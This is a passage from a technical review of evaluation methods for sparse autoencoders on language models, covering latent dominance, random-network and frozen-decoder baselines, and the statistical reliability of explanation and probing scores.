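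The paper's main finding concerns dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation on an input. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently firing latents accounted for 7.8% of this total, even though the dictionaries contained thousands of latents. The paper tests explanations by asking a language model to rank three passages by how strongly they activate the latent. The model ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and it wasn't significant for Gated or JumpReLU SAEs. But it suggests that an unweighted average slightly overstates how well most dictionaries can be explained, because the latents that matter most to a reader are a little harder to explain.

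Redundancy was more uneven. The paper counts two latents as redundant if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is at least 0.7. In the median SAE, the dominant latents had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. In ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small, about 5% of the dominant latents had a redundant partner of similar dominance at the two smaller widths, and about 10% did at a width of 65,536.

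Explanation scores can miss this redundancy. In one TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in a sample of text, but only 7 times together, so an explainer would probably describe them as two clear, separate units. Yet their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations made the model more likely to predict the word "aim", by similar amounts. The paper calls this feature sharding, in which one direction has several latents, each for a different context. This is only one example, but it shows how a dictionary can have more distinct descriptions than distinct effects.

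### Does width help single-latent probing?

A wider dictionary gives a probe more latents to choose from, which could raise its score in two ways. One is luck. The figures that follow are a rough calculation, not a result from any of these papers. Suppose no latent has anything to do with the concept, and the researcher picks the one with the highest accuracy on $n$ balanced training texts. Each latent's accuracy then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, and the expected best of $m$ independent latents is roughly

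$$0.5+z_m\,\frac{0.5}{\sqrt n},$$

where $z_m$, the expected maximum of $m$ standard normal values, is about 3.6 for 4,096 latents and 4.3 for 65,536. With 1,000 training texts, the best useless latent would reach about 0.56 in the smaller dictionary and 0.57 in the larger one. With SAEBench's 4,000 training texts, both figures are about 0.53. On the separate test texts, these latents would all fall back to 0.50, so luck of this kind can't explain a higher score for a wider dictionary.

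A larger dictionary also has more chances to include a latent that tracks something with a real but incidental correlation with the label. A latent that tracks text length, like the one Kantamneni and colleagues found, can still predict news topics on the test texts. If the latents' true accuracies varied around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same formula would give a best accuracy of 0.68 for 4,096 latents and 0.71 for 65,536, and test texts from the same source wouldn't remove the difference. The assumed spread is arbitrary and real latents aren't independent, but the direction of the effect is clear.

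Splitting and absorption have the opposite effect, because they leave no single latent for the whole concept. Leask and colleagues probed eight GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all with an L0 between 35 and 44, on eight datasets. They describe the relationship between width and single-latent accuracy as complex and dependent on the dataset. TPP generally declined with width, though not steadily. The choice of concepts could therefore change how two dictionaries of different widths rank, even when their L0 is nearly equal.

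### Matching width and sweeping L0

The imaginary SAE with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1 shows what can go wrong when width isn't fixed. In a finite version, each latent would stand for a small group of nearly identical contexts. The SAE would reconstruct well and be as sparse as possible. Its explanations would probably score highly too, since a pattern like "the word 'sure' after 'make' in recipes" is easy to recognise among random passages. But the SAE would have memorised its data and have no general concepts. If a latent covered only 1% of the texts about some concept, a probe on that latent would have an accuracy of about 0.505 on a balanced test.

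A fair comparison has to account for L0 as well as width, because L0 affects nearly every measure. In SAEBench, a lower L0 often improved explanation scores, while a higher L0 improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. TPP and RAVEL scores were best at an L0 above 400, well outside the usual range, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found that both mostly track reconstruction. A method with a higher L0 can therefore score higher on RAVEL and lower on explanations even if it was trained equally well.

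The dominance results in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* are an example of this problem. Training settings were reused from other models, so the median L0 ranged from 49 for BatchTopK SAEs to 1,383 for Gated ones. JumpReLU SAEs, with a median of 682, seemed to have no significant problem with their dominant latents. But on synthetic data with controlled sparsity, all 15 JumpReLU SAEs had the dominance problem, more than for any other architecture. According to the paper, better matching could reverse some of its comparisons between architectures.

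Matching SAEs at a single L0 can also mislead, because their ranking can change with L0. On single-latent probing, Matryoshka SAEs lead at moderate L0, but ReLU SAEs lead above an L0 of 200. Karvonen and colleagues advise training several SAEs of each kind with an L0 between 20 and 200 and comparing their scores across that range. Even that range may not suit some dictionaries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites evidence that many commonly used SAEs have too low an L0, which makes their latents mix correlated features.

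Jin and colleagues came close to this standard. All their SAEs had 65,536 latents, and they compared them at L0 values of 60, 80, 100 and 120, with five training seeds at 100. Matryoshka SAEs had the least splitting and absorption but were the only ones to lose reconstruction quality. Jin and colleagues' own method adds a penalty to BatchTopK that discourages latents with similar directions from sharing a feature. It reduced splitting and absorption without hurting reconstruction. The explanation scores hardly changed, so a researcher looking only at those would have had no reason to prefer the new method to BatchTopK.

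## Random models and random dictionaries as baselines

A null baseline removes only what a score is supposed to be evidence for. If a researcher takes a high score as evidence that an SAE has found features the network learned, they can randomise the network's weights and run the same pipeline again, and learned features can't explain whatever score remains. Comparison with chance is less specific. A dictionary that scores 0.90 on a balanced detection test is well above the score of about 0.5 expected from guessing, but that gap doesn't show how much of the score depends on learned features, because guessing uses none of the text, network, dictionary or explanation.

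A simple summary is the share of the above-chance score that survives:

$$R=\frac{S_{\text{null}}-S_{\text{chance}}}{S_{\text{real}}-S_{\text{chance}}}.$$

If the real score is 0.90, the null score is 0.70 and chance is 0.50, the null score is half as far above chance as the real score, so $R = 0.5$. If $R$ is close to 1, the score would have been nearly as high without whatever the null baseline removes.

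The meaning of a result depends on the null it is compared with. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes a standard of evidence for claims about how models explain themselves, uses two nulls, and a result can beat one but not the other. One is a random direction with the same covariance as the model's activations, which tests whether any typical direction would produce the effect. The other is a fit to shuffled labels, which tests whether the fitting procedure alone produces the effect.

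### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with four altered versions:

- In the re-randomised version, Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance replaced each weight matrix.
- A second re-randomised version kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output.
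- The step-0 version was the model as it stood before training.
- The control kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so the model never received the same word in the same form twice.

Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 latents per SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing, with AUC as the metric. On Pythia-6.9B, the trained and random versions had overlapping results, while the control was close to 0.5. Heap and colleagues also print the individual scores of two randomly chosen latents from each of eight layers. Averaging those gives:

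| Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing, layers 16–28 | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised throughout | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Each figure covers only eight latents, so small differences aren't meaningful. Over all 16 latents, the trained model averages 0.85 and the three random models average 0.84 to 0.87. The random models score higher in the later layers, although the trained model should have its most sophisticated features there.

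The last two columns suggest why. Token entropy measures how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens:

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token $v$ in its strongest examples. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0. In the trained model, entropy rises with depth, while in the random models it stays low. One latent in layer 28 of a re-randomised model fires only on the ampersand and has a perfect fuzzing score. Another, in layer 24, fires on "looks" and on "trail", and its explanation simply lists both words. It scored 0.93, although nobody would call it a single concept.

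The control has the highest entropy of all, and nobody can explain its latents, so high entropy isn't good in itself. The random models lack latents with both high entropy and a high score. One such latent in the trained model fires on numbers used as identifiers, such as house numbers in addresses, and has an entropy of 0.41 and a fuzzing score of 0.96. This latent and the ampersand latent count as about equally good in an average score.

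Explanation scores did separate trained from random networks in some settings. Heap and colleagues found relatively low scores for random versions of the smallest models, though the gap between random and trained models narrowed as the models grew. They also note that Anthropic's early work on one-layer transformers found a clear difference. Some faults in the SAE also lower the scores. On Pythia-1B, SAEs trained on only a million tokens scored much worse in the later layers. But SAEs with only twice as many latents as activation dimensions, and only four latents active at a time, scored about as well as the standard ones, despite much worse reconstruction.

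### Why random networks have readable latents

The probable reason is that text is already sparse before a network processes it. Suppose an input is $x=Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are feature directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z.$$

Multiplying by $W$ changes the directions from $D$ to $WD$ but leaves the sparse coefficients $z$ unchanged. An SAE trained on $Wx$ may therefore find $z$ even though $W$ is untrained.

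The tokens themselves are the simplest sparse coefficients in a language model, because only one of many thousands of possible tokens occurs at each position. Even a random network gives each token a consistent vector, and the residual stream carries that vector to later layers. In layer 24 of a fully re-randomised model, for example, one latent fires only on "vegetables".

The control fits this account. Its tokens have no consistent vectors, so there are no token latents to find, and the scores drop to chance. The control can't rule out that the trained weights contribute to the scores, because the trained network was receiving inputs unlike those it was trained on. But it does make it less likely that scorers relied only on the marks in the fuzzing test, as some of Chen's explanation-free rules do. If they had, the control should also have scored well above 0.5.

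Real networks also have nonlinearities, which may add sparse structure of their own. Heap and colleagues generated artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed it through a random two-layer MLP. They did the same with Gaussian noise. SAEs could represent the structured inputs much more sparsely than the noise, but the difference nearly disappeared for the MLP's outputs. A random network can therefore make structureless data look sparse. Heap and colleagues leave open whether structure preserved from the input or structure added by the network matters more in random transformers.

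On either account, the SAE is describing the random network correctly. The network's activations contain information about tokens, and latents that fire on one token are easy to explain. But the score isn't evidence of what the network learned. The account also predicts a larger gap between trained and random networks where useful concepts aren't already sparse in the input. Earlier work on chess is consistent with this prediction, since SAEs found considerably more structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues note that a concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare in chess, whereas most concepts in language are rare.

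### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. They used three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent has a fixed random direction, while the encoder trains normally.
- In the frozen encoder, a fixed random projection decides which contexts activate a latent. Only the thresholds and the decoder train.
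- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

They trained these alongside ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, and on Llama 3 8B, with 131,072. For the explanation scores, GPT-4o-mini explained 200 latents per dictionary from up to 15 strongly activating passages each, then classified 50 other activating passages and 50 random ones. They tested causal editing with RAVEL, the Paris-to-Japan test from SAEBench.

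The headline results, for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma, are close:

| | Best baseline | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Many latents in the partly random dictionaries had sensible explanations, such as words for kindness or expressions about deadlines and future events. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, and that the usual metrics therefore can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

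### How close the baselines really come

No single baseline produced all three headline figures. The 0.69 for probing belongs to the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for causal editing to the soft-frozen one. The full results for the same layer, averaged over three training seeds, are:

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
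| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reconstructs. Each baseline does clearly worse on at least one of the two other tests. The frozen decoder also contains some information about the model, because in this version its random directions come from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations.

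The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline and also the least random. A unit vector $d$ with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction $r$ has the form

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $r$ that training can choose freely, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, in which two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304}\approx0.02$. Even the closest of 73,728 random directions to a given feature would have a cosine of only about 0.09. A soft-frozen latent can point $u$ at the feature and reach about 0.6. It is therefore "near its random initialisation" in one sense, and yet can be far closer to a real feature than any random direction is likely to be.

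Korznikov and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They calculate a probability below $10^{-315}$ that any soft-frozen latent could line up exactly with an arbitrary feature. But this doesn't rule out a latent reaching a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, which may be enough to edit the model's behaviour.

They also tried tighter limits, which make it possible to see how much the freedom to move matters. The last row is a frozen decoder with the same kind of starting directions:

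| Minimum cosine with start | Room for a learned component | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues stress that the probing and editing scores change little between 0.80 and 0.95. But the causal editing score falls by 0.12 when the directions are completely fixed, so it does depend on learned directions, though a small learned component is apparently enough.

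Probing accuracy hardly changes in any row because probing ignores the decoder, and the encoder trains freely in all four cases. These explanation scores also ignore the decoder, so the frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for both kinds of score, and it falls well short of the trained SAE. Only about 30% of its latents had an explanation score above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Its probing accuracy of 0.638 keeps 62% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. That is a lot for random activation patterns, and Korznikov and colleagues suspect that with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any concept by chance.

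The causal editing scores should be measured from 0.5 rather than 0. The RAVEL score averages how often the edit changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the others alone, so an edit that does nothing would get 0 on the first part, 1 on the second, and 0.5 overall. One frozen decoder on Llama failed to train, and it explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. On Llama and in a later layer of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the baselines came close because hardly any of the edits worked. The middle layer of Gemma gives a more useful comparison. There the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 at an L0 of 160 or more, and the trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74. Measured from 0.5, the frozen decoder's gain was between a third and a half of the trained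 SAE's.

Across models, layers and baselines, the trained SAEs were also significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The remaining comparisons aren't good evidence of equality, because each used only three seeds. Given the spread that Korznikov and colleagues report, their headline probing gap of 0.03 would have needed to be about 0.04 to be significant. Some gaps were larger than the headline one. In the later layer of Gemma, a trained JumpReLU SAE had a probing accuracy of 0.813, compared with 0.736 for the best baseline.

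"Match" is too strong a word for the strictly frozen baselines, and the soft-frozen one can still learn. The narrower conclusion holds up well, especially for explanation scores. A dictionary whose directions can barely move from their random starting points can score 0.87 or 0.88, so a score that high is weak evidence that the directions are right. Reconstruction separated the trained SAEs from the baselines most reliably, but it isn't a substitute, because SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test reconstructed well while missing most of the true features.

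### Gaps between methods and gaps to the baseline

These results also make a small lead hard to interpret. Letting the decoder train freely raised explanation scores by only 0.02 or 0.03 over the soft-frozen baseline. If a new architecture beats an old one by 0.03, its lead is as large as the entire gain from training the decoder freely. The new architecture could be a major advance, or its lead could come from something the baseline would share, such as a lower firing rate.

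To tell these apart, the researcher can build a separate baseline for each method and compare the margins:

$$(S_A-N_A)-(S_B-N_B),$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the baseline scores. Suppose A scores 0.85 and its baseline 0.82, while B scores 0.80 and its baseline 0.72. A leads by 0.05, but its margin over its own baseline is 0.03 and B's is 0.08. This isn't proof that B is better, because scores near the top of the scale have less room to rise. It does mean that A's lead is poor evidence of better learned features.

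Heap and colleagues' method would extend naturally to the comparison of transcoders with SAEs. Researchers could train both dictionaries on a randomly initialised Pythia-160M and score them in the same way. If most of the skip transcoder's 11.8-point lead in fuzzing remained, that part of the lead would not depend on what the model had learned. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders and don't claim that their numbers apply to them.

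They advise anyone proposing a new architecture to train all three frozen baselines with the same data and settings, use several seeds, and compare the results separately for each metric. An untrained SAE is another baseline that takes little compute, and it can expose a bad metric. For example, Chanin found that SCR and TPP scores fell during training when the test removed 500 latents, as if training had made the SAEs worse.

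Researchers have begun to run such controls on their own claims. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect changes that supervised fine-tuning makes to a model. A dictionary of random directions with the same width and L0 also detected them, so the paper no longer calls the effect an SAE signature. According to the paper, the trained SAE is still needed to name the latents that changed, and this control can't show whether those names are right.

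Neither group of critics concludes that SAEs are useless. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained transformers than in random ones.

A more demanding test can separate a trained dictionary from a random one. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) used an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B to predict the outcomes of clinical trials from their protocols. A latent counted as a named concept only if a second language model, given just the name, could predict which passages activate it with a correlation of at least 0.7. Only 1,772 of 11,082 named latents passed. When Shen fitted the same predictor to a random dictionary or to neurons, the share of units that could be named was roughly half as large. Firing rate may explain part of that difference, if random directions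 and neurons are active on much more of the text. Still, a strict threshold leaves more room for a difference to appear than an average score near 0.9 does.

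## Noise and pipeline settings

A score can support a ranking only if scoring the same dictionary again, with a new random seed or new passages, gives nearly the same number. Two audits from 2026 tested this. Van der Ben and colleagues found that explanation scores depend more on pipeline settings than on the SAE's architecture. Chanin found that SAEBench's explanation score barely changes from run to run. The findings are compatible because van der Ben and colleagues looked mainly at the scores of single latents, while Chanin looked at averages over 1,000 latents.

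### The intraclass correlation

The usual measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC). Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Here the variance of interest is the stable differences between latents. Suppose latent $i$ scores

$$x_{ij}=\mu+r_i+c_j+v_{ij}$$

in run $j$. The overall average is $\mu$, the latent's lasting difference from it is $r_i$, any shift that affects every latent in that run is $c_j$, and the remaining error is $v_{ij}$. Without a shared shift,

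$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_v^2}.$$

If the latents' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, and rerunning the test also moves each score by about 0.10, the ICC is 0.5. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor, values up to 0.75 moderate and higher ones good. The ICC should lie between 0 and 1, but *Statistical measures of motor, sensory and cognitive performance across repeated robot-based testing* notes that estimates can be negative in practice. This happens when repeated scores of one latent are no more alike than scores of different latents.

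The ICC is a ratio, so it can also be low when the latents hardly differ. With true differences of 0.02 and errors of 0.03, the ICC is 0.31, even though every score is nearly right.

### Changing one setting at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues used two BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. One, from SAEBench, has 16,384 latents and covers Pythia-160M. They trained the other, with 65,536 latents, on Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. In each experiment they aimed for about 250 active latents and changed one setting:

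- The corpus was the Pile (a mixed collection of text), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub, with 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each.
- The draw was one of five random samples of 10 passages from each latent's 100 strongest.
- The explainer was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- The wording was the original explanation or one of three paraphrases.

Gemini Flash was always the scorer. The ICCs, with Pythia first and Apertus second, were:

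| Setting varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation has little effect on simulation and detection scores. Gemini both wrote and judged the paraphrases, which could have raised the ICCs, but on Pythia the two ICCs were still 0.80 and 0.87 when GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases. Changing the passages reduces the scores' reliability much more. Every ICC in the first two rows is poor, even when the passages are drawn from the same 100.

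For example, the explainer described one Pythia latent in nearly the same words in all five draws, as responding to algebraic or mathematical equations. The latent's simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Checking only whether the explanations agreed would not have revealed the variation in simulation scores.

The ranking of latents is unstable too. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring latents from each pair of runs, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on either. They then divided it by the value expected from random lists of ten:

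$$\text{lift}=\frac{J_{\text{observed}}}{k/(2N-k)},$$

where $k$ is the length of the lists and $N$ the number of latents. For simulation, the average lift between draws was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus, so the top tens overlapped no more than random lists would. For detection it was 2.09 and 0.99. With 239 latents, even a lift of 2.09 means that two top tens share less than one latent on average. Between paraphrases, by contrast, detection on Pythia had a lift of 43, which means about nine shared latents out of ten. Someone who picks out the "most interpretable" latents for closer study may therefore be picking them almost at random, unless the list holds up on new passages.

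Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing is unreliable under every change, but this may be true only of their version of the test. Its average scores were about 0.51 to 0.57, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, which left little room for scores to differ between latents. Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing scores had a median of 0.76. Paulo and Belrose also found a correlation of 0.77 between fuzzing and human performance on the intruder task. Random error limits a score's correlation with anything else to roughly the square root of its reliability. A score with an ICC of 0.25 could therefore hardly have a correlation above 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose's fuzzing test must have been considerably more reliable than that.

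### Shifts that affect every latent

Van der Ben and colleagues write that average scores are stable across most conditions. That is true of detection and fuzzing, whose averages changed by at most 0.02 between draws. It isn't true of simulation:

| Average simulation score | Pythia | Apertus | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.055 |
| Draw 2 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.068 |
| Draw 3 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.063 |
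| Draw 4 | 0.081 | 0.085 | −0.004 |
| Draw 5 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.004 |

Purity averages also varied widely, from 0.30 to 0.62 on Pythia. The two models' averages rose and fell together from draw to draw, so something about each draw affected all latents. One possible cause is that the software reused its random seeds and took the same ranks from every latent's top 100. An average below zero suggests a problem, because even useless predictions should average about 0.

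These shifts also distort the ICC. For draws, van der Ben and colleagues used the one-way ICC, which assumes that $c_j=0$. Liljequist and colleagues call this version invalid and misleading when a whole round of measurements shifts. Suppose three latents score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in one draw, and 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 in the next. Their order and spacing are the same in both draws, but the one-way ICC is 0. The consistency ICC, which ignores shared shifts, is 1.

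Simulation and purity remain unreliable even after the correction. A rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads on Pythia gives each a consistency ICC of about 0.12. For simulation, the overlap between top tens, which a shared shift can't change, was also close to chance. So the draws both moved all the scores together and changed how the latents ranked.

### When a corpus effect is real

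A low ICC across corpora is harder to interpret, because a latent may really respond to different things in different texts. One Pythia latent fires on bacteria and infections in the Pile and on computer viruses in GitHub code. Both descriptions predicted its activations well. For another latent, the explanation changed from product descriptions on the Pile to disclosures and directives on Wikipedia, and the simulation score fell from 0.81 to 0.44. This latent may be specialised, or the Wikipedia examples may have been poor.

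Van der Ben and colleagues report poor reliability even between the Pile and C4, which are similar corpora, so specialisation is a less convincing explanation there. Part of the problem may be their small sample of 10,000 passages, which contain 320,000 tokens, compared with the 10 million that Delphi used. The corpus also determines which latents get a score. On Pythia, 258 of the sampled latents fired at least once on the Pile, but only 215 did on Wikipedia. Requiring ten activating passages would have removed about half of the Apertus latents, probably the rarer ones.

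### How much depends on the architecture

Van der Ben and colleagues also scored a Matryoshka and a ReLU SAE on each model, and estimated how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. The percentages, again with Pythia first, are:

| Source | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 | 24 / 23 |
| Draw | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 | 63 / 62 |
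| Explainer | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 7 / 9 |
| Paraphrase | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 | 7 / 5 |
| Architecture | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

The main finding is that the four pipeline settings together outweigh architecture for every score. Comparing the sum of four sources with a single one favors the settings, but corpus alone also outweighs architecture in every column. The percentages in each column add up to about 100%, so they seem to leave out the stable differences between latents.

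A researcher could make the same SAE architecture rank first or last by choosing the score. On Pythia, the Matryoshka SAE had the lowest simulation average of the three architectures (0.60, against 0.76 for ReLU) but the highest detection average (0.68, against 0.66). On Apertus, BatchTopK came last on simulation and first on detection.

These comparisons are weak evidence that architecture hardly matters. They involve only three SAEs per model, and the sparsity wasn't matched on Apertus. The reported share of inactive latents implies that the ReLU SAE had about 4,000 latents active on each token, compared with 160 for BatchTopK. The detection effect on Apertus also isn't small, although Van der Ben and colleagues describe every Apertus effect that way. BatchTopK averaged 0.70 against 0.62, a lead of about 0.7 standard deviations based on their reported spreads. That lead is doubtful, though,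 because the same BatchTopK SAE averaged only 0.62 in the explainer experiment, which used the same corpus, explainer and scorer. The two experiments may have kept different kinds of latents.

### Repeating a benchmark on one SAE

Chanin ran each SAEBench test five times on a public Gemma 2 2B SAE with 65,000 latents. Only the random seed changed, so any difference between the runs is noise:

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest trustworthy difference |
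|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column is the gap that two SAEs, scored once each, must exceed before noise becomes an unlikely explanation. If one run has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt2$. Chanin had only an estimate $s$ from five runs, so the usual factor of 1.96 for 95% confidence rises to 2.78, from the $t$-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

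$$|\Delta|^*=2.78\times\sqrt2\times s\approx3.93\,s.$$

For the explanation score, the smallest trustworthy difference is $3.93\times0.004\approx0.016$. After one run of each method, a lead of 0.01 is therefore too small to trust, while a lead of 0.05 is well outside the noise. TPP is much noisier relative to its scores. With 10 latents zeroed, its smallest trustworthy difference is about 0.04, which is larger than its average score of 0.025.

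Repeating the test makes it possible to trust smaller differences between SAEs. With $S$ runs per SAE, Chanin's formula becomes $t_{2S-2}\,s\sqrt{2/S}$, which is about $2.3s$ for three runs and $1.5s$ for five. (The paper's text gives 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from the formula.) The smallest trustworthy difference in explanation scores then falls to about 0.009 with three runs and 0.006 with five. Chanin got similar standard deviations for the explanation score on three other SAEs.

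### Steady averages of noisy scores

An average can be steady even when the scores behind it are not. Over $n$ latents, the average in run $j$ is

$$\bar x_j=\mu+c_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(r_i+v_{ij}).$$

Chance variation in the last term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Suppose we score 200 latents from each of two dictionaries, and the scores within each dictionary have a standard deviation of 0.15. Each average then has a standard error of $0.15/\sqrt{200}\approx0.011$, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.015. The averages must differ by about $1.96\times0.015\approx0.03$ to be distinguishable. This threshold is the same whether the spread in scores comes from real differences between latents or entirely from errors. If it came entirely from errors, the ICC would be 0 and a list of the best latents would be worthless, but the averages would be just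 as precise.

The SAEBench explanation score, designed by Karvonen and colleagues, uses only 14 test passages per latent, so one wrong answer changes a latent's score by 0.07. When Chanin scored the same 1,000 latents in every run, the average score still varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.002 to 0.003 on the four SAEs. If the errors are independent, that implies an error of 0.06 to 0.09 for each latent, or about one passage in 14. Errors of this size almost entirely cancel out in the average but can easily change which of two latents scores higher.

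By the same reasoning, sampling noise can't explain the transcoder's lead over the SAE in Paulo and colleagues' comparison. They scored 500 latents per dictionary, so with a spread of 0.15, a gap of about 0.02 would be enough to rule out sampling noise. The skip transcoder's smallest detection lead was 0.038. This calculation doesn't cover variation from retraining the dictionaries with new seeds.

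Averaging over more latents doesn't remove the shared shift $c_j$. The shift matters much less when both methods go through the same pipeline. In the five draws above, the average for Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52, but its gap to Apertus stayed between 0 and 0.07. If one paper had used draw 3 for Apertus and another had used draw 5 for Pythia, a reader comparing the two papers would have seen Apertus lead by 0.58.

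Differences in settings between papers can change scores by much more than random sampling does. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses the SAEBench explanation test and describes its prompts as following the defaults. But its test set has 2 passages from the latent's strongest activations, 10 sampled in proportion to activation and 2 random ones, while the original has 2, 2 and 10 respectively. If the paper describes its test set correctly, 12 of the 14 passages activate the latent, and a scorer that always answers "yes" gets 0.86. On the original test, the same scorer would get about 0.29. The paper also uses Qwen3-32B as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, even though both tests have the same name.

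Even a fixed pipeline doesn't remove method-dependence, such as the advantage that random negatives can give to rare latents.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

A repeatable score may still fail to distinguish the SAEs that researchers want to compare. Chanin tested this on two groups of SAEs with 32,768 latents, all trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. One group had four very different SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with an L0 of 50 or 100. The other had four versions of one Matryoshka design that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. Chanin trained each version with three seeds and scored all the SAEs repeatedly during training.

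SCR and TPP often fell as training went on, including when the test zeroed fewer than 500 latents. TPP fell for all four SAEs in the first group when the test zeroed 50 or more latents. Even with 10 latents zeroed, SCR fell by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion training tokens for the two BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin regards these declines as a clear sign that the scores are faulty.

SCR might also have fallen because the BatchTopK SAE really did become worse at isolating a concept in a few latents, since training rewards splitting and absorption as reconstruction improves. The Matryoshka SAE with the same L0 of 50, whose design discourages splitting and absorption, showed a slight rise in SCR when the test zeroed 10 or 20 latents. But this doesn't easily explain why SCR also fell for Matryoshka SAEs when the test zeroed 50 or more. Chanin's tests on synthetic data with known features give further reasons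 to distrust both scores.

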